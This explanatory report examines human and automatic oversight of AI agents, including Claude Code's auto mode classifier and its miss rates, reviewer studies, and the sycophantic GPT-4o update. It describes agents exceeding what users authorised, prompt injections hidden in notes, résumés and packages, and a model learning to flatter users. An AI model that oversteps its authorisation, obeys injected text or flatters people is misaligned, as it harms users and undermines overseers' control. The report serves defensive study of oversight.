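Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes auto mode, an automatic check that has replaced most of Claude Code's approval requests. Actions that only read information go ahead, and so do edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that programmers can review those edits later. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but the software suspends very broad ones. A second AI model, the classifier, examines most other actions, including commands and requests to websites, before they run.

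The classifier receives the user's messages and the action the agent proposes. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate filter scans that material and adds a warning for the agent if it looks hostile. Anthropic accepts that these restrictions leave the classifier without some relevant information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

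The check has two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and may allow the action. In March the classifier had more than twenty rules for what to block, covering destruction and data theft, weakened security, use of untrusted code or credentials, and changes to shared systems that bypass review.

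A user can override many of these rules by asking for the exact action. Anthropic says that "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination that the organisation does not trust, even if the user asks for it. Someone who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

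Even this "never" is weaker than a technical limit, because the classifier must first recognise the theft. In Anthropic's March tests it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. An organisation that needs certainty should close the network route. For other actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends that administrators set blocking rules, which apply before the classifier sees the action and which users can't override. Administrators can also require a person's approval for chosen commands and leave auto mode on for the rest. Those rules match the way a command is written, however, so they may miss the same command written differently.

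When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and users cannot change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next request. If nobody is present to approve actions, current versions refuse the action but let the agent keep working, whereas the March design ended the run. An organisation that leaves agents unattended may therefore want its own rule for stopping them.

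Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a trial version of auto mode on 24 March and general availability on 10 July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's later documentation, it is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider. Users and administrators can choose another default. Manual mode is the default for organisations with Anthropic's settings for protected US health data, and for non-interactive runs in recent versions.

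### How accurate the check is

In March, Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and found a false alarm rate of 0.4%. It also tested the check on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. The check missed 17% of these. The fast stage alone would have missed only 6.6%, but with a false alarm rate of 8.5%, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

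The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it excludes any dangerous action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

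An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "stale" computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. They decided beforehand which targets the agent was allowed to touch in each task. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

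The classifier evaluated 160 of the 253 actions. On those, its miss rate was 70.3% and its false alarm rate was 31.9%. Auto mode blocked more in settings labelled high-risk, but it also blocked many more safe actions there. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

| Test | Actions | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' real actions | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
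| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions in ambiguous tasks | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier evaluated | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Their tasks placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, which may be less common in ordinary work. They tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in simulated environments. Another AI model graded all the actions, and a human who rechecked 50 of them agreed with it on 44. Anthropic has also changed the check since April. Still, people do give vague instructions, and the study shows how much a miss rate can depend on the type of work. No organisation should assume that 17%, or any other published figure, applies to its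 own agent.

Anthropic's August post gives more favourable evidence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the check. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic warns that these figures do not describe real traffic.

Other evidence in the post is weaker than it looks. In a prompt injection test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts, on average, succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

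Anthropic also used an AI model to re-grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many others do the same, manual sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm, however carefully people review them.

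Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the check is "doing real work". Like a rejection rate, this figure doesn't measure how many of the stopped actions were dangerous.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode because it sells Claude Code, and agents that stop less often get more work done. The August post reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and it compares auto mode favourably with a product from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Anthropic ran or commissioned the safety tests in the post. To its credit, it also published the 17% figure, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which supports the fifth step of the sorting procedure.

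### The staffing sum

Human review takes time, and an organisation can calculate how much before it promises to review anything. Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a clerk spends 30 seconds reviewing each. That comes to about 16.7 hours of review a day. If a clerk can review carefully for six hours a day, the wholesaler needs almost three clerks who do nothing else.

If clerks see only the 40 changes of bank details and spend five minutes on each, the reviews take 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours, a little over half of one clerk's reviewing day. Five minutes, unlike thirty seconds, is enough to telephone the supplier on a number already on file, which would expose most forged emails. Spending five minutes on each of the 2,000 actions would take 167 hours a day and require about 28 clerks.

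An automatic check on the other 1,960 actions would also create work. If nearly all of them were safe and a clerk had to settle every false alarm, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about eight cases a day, or 40 minutes of work at five minutes each. At 31.9%, the rate Ji and colleagues measured on the actions the classifier evaluated, it would mean about 625 cases and 52 hours of work a day. Nobody measured either rate on invoices, so the wholesaler should try the check on a few weeks of past actions before deciding how many clerks to assign.

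Real companies face similar costs. The Business Times cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. The article's author works for a technology vendor, and a single agent is weak evidence about others. Still, a cost of that size gives managers a strong reason to cut the time for each review.

Some days are also busier than the average. If 120 changes of bank details arrive at the end of a month, reviewing them takes ten hours, and the clerks will be tempted to spend two minutes on each. The wholesaler can prevent this by holding unreviewed changes, and payments to those suppliers, until the next day. Some suppliers will be paid late, but a late payment is easier to put right than a payment to a thief.

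## Testing whether reviewers catch dangerous requests

The wholesaler divides work on the assumption that a clerk who examines a forged change of bank details will usually refuse it. Testing that assumption requires giving clerks requests that the tester knows are dangerous and counting how many they refuse. Anthropic ran a similar test with Claude Code in 2026, and people caught very little.

### One dangerous command per session

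Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

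The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

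The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and other people who saw it late. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. Testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

The setting was also artificial. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they probably thought their job was to finish the coding task. A programmer working on a company's live database has more reason to read each request. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may try harder than usual. It also isn't clear how much the testers resembled Claude Code's users, because Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while a chart caption that Willison reproduces calls them developers.

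More seriously, Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side of this experiment. A tester who refused one request in ten at random would have caught about 10% of the dangerous commands. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier with written rules. Ji and colleagues found that the same check did much worse on ambiguous tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that performed better.

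Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions supports the same conclusion. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The sessions took place in May and June 2026, and the account holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grading model scored harm from 0 to 10, and both percentages count only sessions that scored 7 or more, where a 7 is about as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The manual sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

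However, these percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if both modes caused harm equally often. The grading model may also have made mistakes. The experiment is better evidence about reviewers, because every tester faced a known danger.

### What a person adds to an automatic check

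Anthropic's figures indicate that adding a person to auto mode catches few extra commands, although auto mode catches 89% on its own and a person catches 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers' other 137 refusals must have been commands that auto mode also blocked, which leaves 110 that neither caught.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
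|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A person who read every request would have stopped one extra dangerous command in about 175 sessions.

The testers were worse at catching the commands that the check missed than the ones it caught. If the testers and the check had made their errors independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the check's 116 misses, or about 16, but they caught only 6. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, provided the sessions were independent of one another.

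For the same reason, an organisation can't simply multiply two miss rates. Here the product is 86.4% × 11.0% = 9.5%, but the true combined miss rate was 110 in 1,053, or 10.4%. The difference is small only because the testers added so little in the first place. Suppose a much better reviewer misses 40% of dangerous requests overall. Multiplying that by the check's 11% gives a reassuring 4.4%. If the same reviewer misses 80% of the requests that get past the check, the real figure is 8.8%, twice as high. The correct calculation is:

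combined miss rate = check's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on what the check allowed

Only a test that gives both of them the same dangerous requests can supply the last number.

A person and a classifier make the same error when the same disguise fools both. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before it runs the tests, using a tool that actually steals data. In a simpler example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A person and a classifier who see only that request have equally little evidence to judge it by. By contrast, a clerk who telephones a supplier gets evidence that an automated check lacks, because a well-written forgery doesn't change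 the supplier's answer.

An automatic check can also screen actions first and refer only some of them to a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people reviewed every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another 44 people reviewed only the ten actions that the check referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones. Seeing fewer requests did not make them stricter, and they blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions.

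A third group of 35 people wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve each action (95% interval 8 to 32 points). Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so an organisation can't rely on asking reviewers how well they are doing.

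These actions were milder than fraud, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. The study still shows that a check can identify every excessive action yet prevent only about half of them if it leaves the decision to someone who sees no reason to refuse.

### Sensitivity and caution

A reviewer can raise a catch rate by recognising dangerous requests more accurately or just by refusing more requests. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of performance don't show whether a design has shifted people's threshold for acting. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones, from caution, which is how readily the reviewer refuses. Researchers describe caution using a threshold called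 the criterion.

In the simplest version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses, every request arouses some amount of suspicion. The amounts for safe requests form a bell curve. Those for dangerous requests form another of the same width, further along the scale, and the two overlap. The reviewer refuses everything above a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

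*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it.

A reviewer who catches 60% of dangerous requests and refuses 5% of safe ones, which is close to how Yan's first group performed, has *d′* = 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.90. To catch 80% without getting better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones, the reviewer must lower the threshold for refusal until *z*(false alarm rate) = 0.84 − 1.90 = −1.06, which means refusing about 15% of safe requests.

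For the wholesaler's clerks, who see 40 changes of bank details a day, nearly all of them genuine, the same sensitivity allows these choices:

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Genuine changes refused per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 2 |
| 80% | 15% | 6 |
| 90% | 27% | 11 |
| 95% | 40% | 16 |

Refusing a genuine change leads to another phone call and some annoyance, while approving a forged one can lose the wholesaler several payments, so six false alarms a day may be acceptable. Programmers who face hundreds of requests would soon switch the alarms off. To catch 80% of forgeries with only 5% false alarms, the wholesaler has to raise *d′* to about 2.5. Clerks need better evidence to reach that level, and telling them to be more careful probably won't be enough.

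Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much reviewers benefit from better evidence. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screen designs, judged 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions.

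When the screen showed a short description of the action, people caught 45% of the bad requests and refused 8.3% of the good ones. The fullest design showed the user's original words, the exact action and a statement of what the attachment was made from, linked to the evidence. People using it caught 75.8% and refused 14.2%. Both rates rose, so people were more cautious with this screen. They were also better at telling bad requests from good ones, because if only their caution had changed, catching 75.8% of the bad requests would have meant refusing about 29% of the good ones. Calculated from each group's pooled answers, *d′*, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8.

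Better evidence also takes longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest screen and 16 with the short description. Much of the gain came from the extra facts, since people who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log caught 67.5% of dangerous requests. After adjustment, people caught 7.9 percentage points more with the organised version than with the log, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

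Half of the requests in that study were bad, which no real reviewer would expect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people searched for targets that appeared at rates such as 2% or 50% of trials. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects. They also found a smaller share of the targets and raised fewer false alarms, which means they had become less willing to report a target. Rarity may explain part of the gap between Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate and the much higher rates in the other two studies, where bad requests were common, although the tasks and the people differed too. A company's own reviewers are likely to see dangerous requests at least as rarely as Anthropic's testers did.

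### Automation bias and possible remedies

Medicine provides some of the clearest measurements of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI product did not exist, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they attribute to AI, not how a particular tool performs in a hospital.

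*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations from an AI do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It adds that people defer to the AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

People can fail to notice that an agent is working for an attacker. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants ordinary tasks with compromised agents. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate with help from an agent manipulated by a note hidden in a résumé. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Li and colleagues recommend warnings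 that interrupt the work and make checking easy.

Overseers are sometimes good at catching errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, meaning false or invented details, in 6.5% of the answers from a medical model called AMIE. The paper concludes that cardiologists usually identify such errors and that a cardiologist and AMIE together make fewer errors overall. Some of the hallucinations were easy to check, such as a finding that the patient's heart scan report did not mention. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would not include any hallucinations they missed.

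These results vary too much for any of them to replace a test of the wholesaler's clerks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

One remedy is to force reviewers to reflect. Sterz and colleagues, for example, suggest that people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that force reflection in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. The wholesaler could require a clerk to read the supplier's email and type in the new account number before seeing the agent's summary. This is practical for 40 changes a day but not for 2,000 actions.

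Organisations can also add a second reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that more than one person check high-stakes decisions independently, and that the organisation record how often they disagree. Two clerks who each miss 40% of forgeries would together miss 16% if their errors were independent, but they may well miss the same ones. A second clerk who can see the first one's approval may also just follow it.

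*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a cheaper arrangement. A person and an AI system judge a case separately, and a second person decides only when they disagree. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI system with probability *a*, the arrangement is right with probability:

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

With *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, the formula gives about 0.83, slightly better than the AI system alone. Because it multiplies probabilities, the formula assumes independence, which was missing from Anthropic's results. The second person also never sees a forgery that both the first person and the AI system accepted.

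Varying the requests might also help, because people habitually accept dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate, according to research cited by Hossain and colleagues. The wholesaler could ask clerks to confirm a different detail each time, such as the supplier's town or last invoice number. EDPS recommends rotating staff across tasks for a similar reason, but its checklist gives no figures on how much that improves detection. The wholesaler could measure the effect of varying the requests by giving half the clerks the varied form and comparing how many planted forgeries each half catches.

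### Planting tests among real requests

A seeded test is a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, placed among real ones to see whether reviewers notice it. Airports have long used a similar test called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures how well they perform. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

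The wholesaler could set up its own tests as follows:

1. Choose a threat near the top of the ranked list, such as a forged email about new bank details, and write down beforehand why the right answer is to refuse.
2. Make the forgery detectable with the evidence that clerks have. The sender's address might differ by one letter, and a call to the number on file should expose it.
3. Make approval harmless. The payment software should discard a test after the clerk decides, without changing any supplier's record.
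4. Give the list of tests to one person outside the accounts team, who can identify a test at once if a clerk raises an alarm.
5. Run the same forgeries through the automatic check, but show them to the clerks whatever it decides. This yields the wholesaler's own version of the joint table above.
6. Count how many genuine changes the clerks refuse over the same period, since a catch rate means little without a false alarm rate.

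A clerk who phones a real supplier about an invented change of bank details will alarm the supplier. To avoid this, the wholesaler can get a few suppliers' agreement before the test, or invent a supplier whose phone number the tester answers.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests a different test, "mystery shopping", in *Human review*. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI system, the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. This would reveal a clerk who spots a forgery and then backs down. The wholesaler's six steps would miss this if the clerk only had to click "refuse".

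How often to test depends on what the wholesaler wants to learn. One test each working day would make up about 2% of the requests clerks see and would produce 200 results in 40 weeks. One test a week would take almost four years to produce as many.

Frequent tests also expose clerks to dangerous requests more often, which should make them readier to refuse. That is useful, but the measured catch rate may then hold only while the tests continue. Clerks may also become good at recognising the tests in particular. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* includes an experiment on whether the benefit of probes extends to targets that look different from the probes. The wholesaler should vary its forgeries and require clerks to report every suspicious request in the same way, or somebody will eventually dismiss a real attack as another test.

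The clerks should know that tests take place, who sees the results and what the company will do with them, but not when the next test is due. EDPS recommends regular tests only where they do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals, and recommends that failures lead to a search for causes, not scapegoats. Penalties would also stop the results from reflecting how clerks normally work. If a missed test reduces a clerk's bonus, clerks will warn each other about the tests or refuse anything unusual.

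A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If clerks catch 16 of 20 forgeries, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 160 of 200, it runs from about 74% to 85%, so ten times as many tests only cut the interval to about a third of its width. Twenty tests are therefore too few to rank one clerk against another. Even a team that catches 30 out of 30 could have a miss rate of nearly 10%. These intervals apply to real forgeries only if they are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, and an attacker will try to make them harder.

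### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces on camera to a watch list, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this two-person rule.

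These duties do not apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. The duties now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The wholesaler's invoice agent probably falls into neither group.

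It is unclear how anyone would show compliance with rules on human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. Awareness is a weak standard in any case, since most participants in the study by Li and colleagues felt ready for AI risks and still missed the attack.

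Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing that such policies expect of them. He says the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a bad algorithm, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong. EDPS (2025) also warns against adding a human to deflect accountability. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example in which a manager only glances at the candidates that software has marked "red" before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

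The evidence supports Green's premise in some settings more than in others. Anthropic's testers provided almost no protection, whereas Yan's first group stopped more than half of the excessive actions and the cardiologists found most of what a model had made up. People can oversee some systems, but an organisation cannot assume that they can oversee its own.

Some proposals would make organisations prove that oversight works before they rely on it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the Act presupposes systems that people can oversee effectively. It calls for a test of whether they can in each high-risk use. Green would require governments to justify both the algorithm and the oversight with evidence before adopting them. The EDPS goes further in its checklist and says that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not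 go into production until its designers have dealt with the risk.

Such a rule matters only if failing the test has consequences. The wholesaler could decide in advance to rely on its clerks only if the lower end of the confidence interval for their catch rate is above 70%. Catching 160 out of 200 forgeries would pass, but catching 16 out of 20 would not. If the clerks failed, the payment system could hold payments to any new account until the supplier had confirmed the change through a separate channel. The manager who wants the agent should also not be the one who chooses the forgeries, since anyone can get a high score with easy ones.

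## Using feedback from users without being misled or manipulated

A clerk who approves a forged change of bank details affects payments to only one supplier. The wholesaler's raters can do wider damage because the developer retrains the model on their ratings, which can affect every later answer. Even honest ratings can cause this damage. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people and partly blamed ratings that users had given in good faith. The same year, researchers showed in an experiment that a user with no special access could plant false statements in a model by rating its answers.

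### How ratings change a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of data, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Different signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

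Developers can use people's ratings to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as scores. Preference tuning instead adjusts the main model directly on the ratings. One such method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers and a record of which one somebody preferred. Another, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

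A model that pursued reward alone might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore compare it with a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training, and penalise it for moving away. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which training looks for the model with the highest value of:

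average reward − (1/*β*) × distance from the reference model

The distance, which specialists call KL divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. The penalty for this distance is heavy when the number *β* is small, which keeps the model close to the reference. Raising *β* lightens the penalty, so the model can move a long way for a little more reward.

Suppose users mention a mistaken belief and the reference model agrees with them 30% of the time. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the mistake, the ideal solution agrees 54% of the time with *β* = 1 and 76% with *β* = 2. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, those rates would be 2.7% and 6.9%. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, whether the change is good or bad.

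### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear, even when this conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic.

Among other changes, the update made better use of feedback, recent data, and ChatGPT's memory of each user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

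Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

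OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few experienced people felt uneasy about it. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

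OpenAI itself said that the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples that users reported. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said that after an hour's conversation ChatGPT began insisting they were a divine messenger.

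It is hard to determine how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Georgetown Law states more confidently that the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them, but it also quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have isolated their effect, but OpenAI's account reports no such experiment.

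The effect of feedback on the release decision is clearer. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. The company had therefore trained the model partly to win approval and then judged it partly by whether it did. If people like flattery, such a test will favour the more flattering model. The live test was not an independent check on the training data, because both contained the same error.

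The ratings also reflected only users' immediate reactions. OpenAI said in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to enjoyable praise for a bad business plan, then regret it a month later.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to introduce an "alpha" phase for volunteers, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. Such promises depend on someone having the power to refuse a release, and in July 2025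 Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised this release. It added that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had arranged no independent verification.

### Why honest ratings can favour agreement

If people always rated true answers above pleasant ones, training on ratings would reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models have this preference. They took questions with known answers and added a mistaken view from the user, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all.

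Answers that agreed with the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. When they chose from more answers, the chosen answer was more likely to repeat the user's error on the prompts where agreement had scored better, and more likely to correct it on the others. The same training pressure can therefore improve a model on one topic and make it worse on another.

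The researchers built these prompts to contain mistakes, so the 30 to 40% is not a share of ordinary conversations, and the reward models were not OpenAI's. Still, the result shows why a developer can't solve the problem by collecting more ratings of the same kind. Extra ratings reduce random error, but a preference for agreement is a consistent bias, so the reward model will only learn it more accurately.

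Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who shares the mistaken belief in the prompt will prefer an answer that confirms it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs ratings from a chat product are especially risky, because users rate answers to their own questions. The wholesaler could reduce the risk cheaply by having raters judge answers to colleagues' questions.

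Shapira and colleagues also propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty when the model agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty would keep training from making the model more sycophantic, while otherwise changing the result of training as little as possible. In practice, someone has to identify which users are mistaken and detect when an answer endorses a mistake, which it may do through tone or selective emphasis. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's errors during training. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the full method, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

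### What OpenAI has measured since

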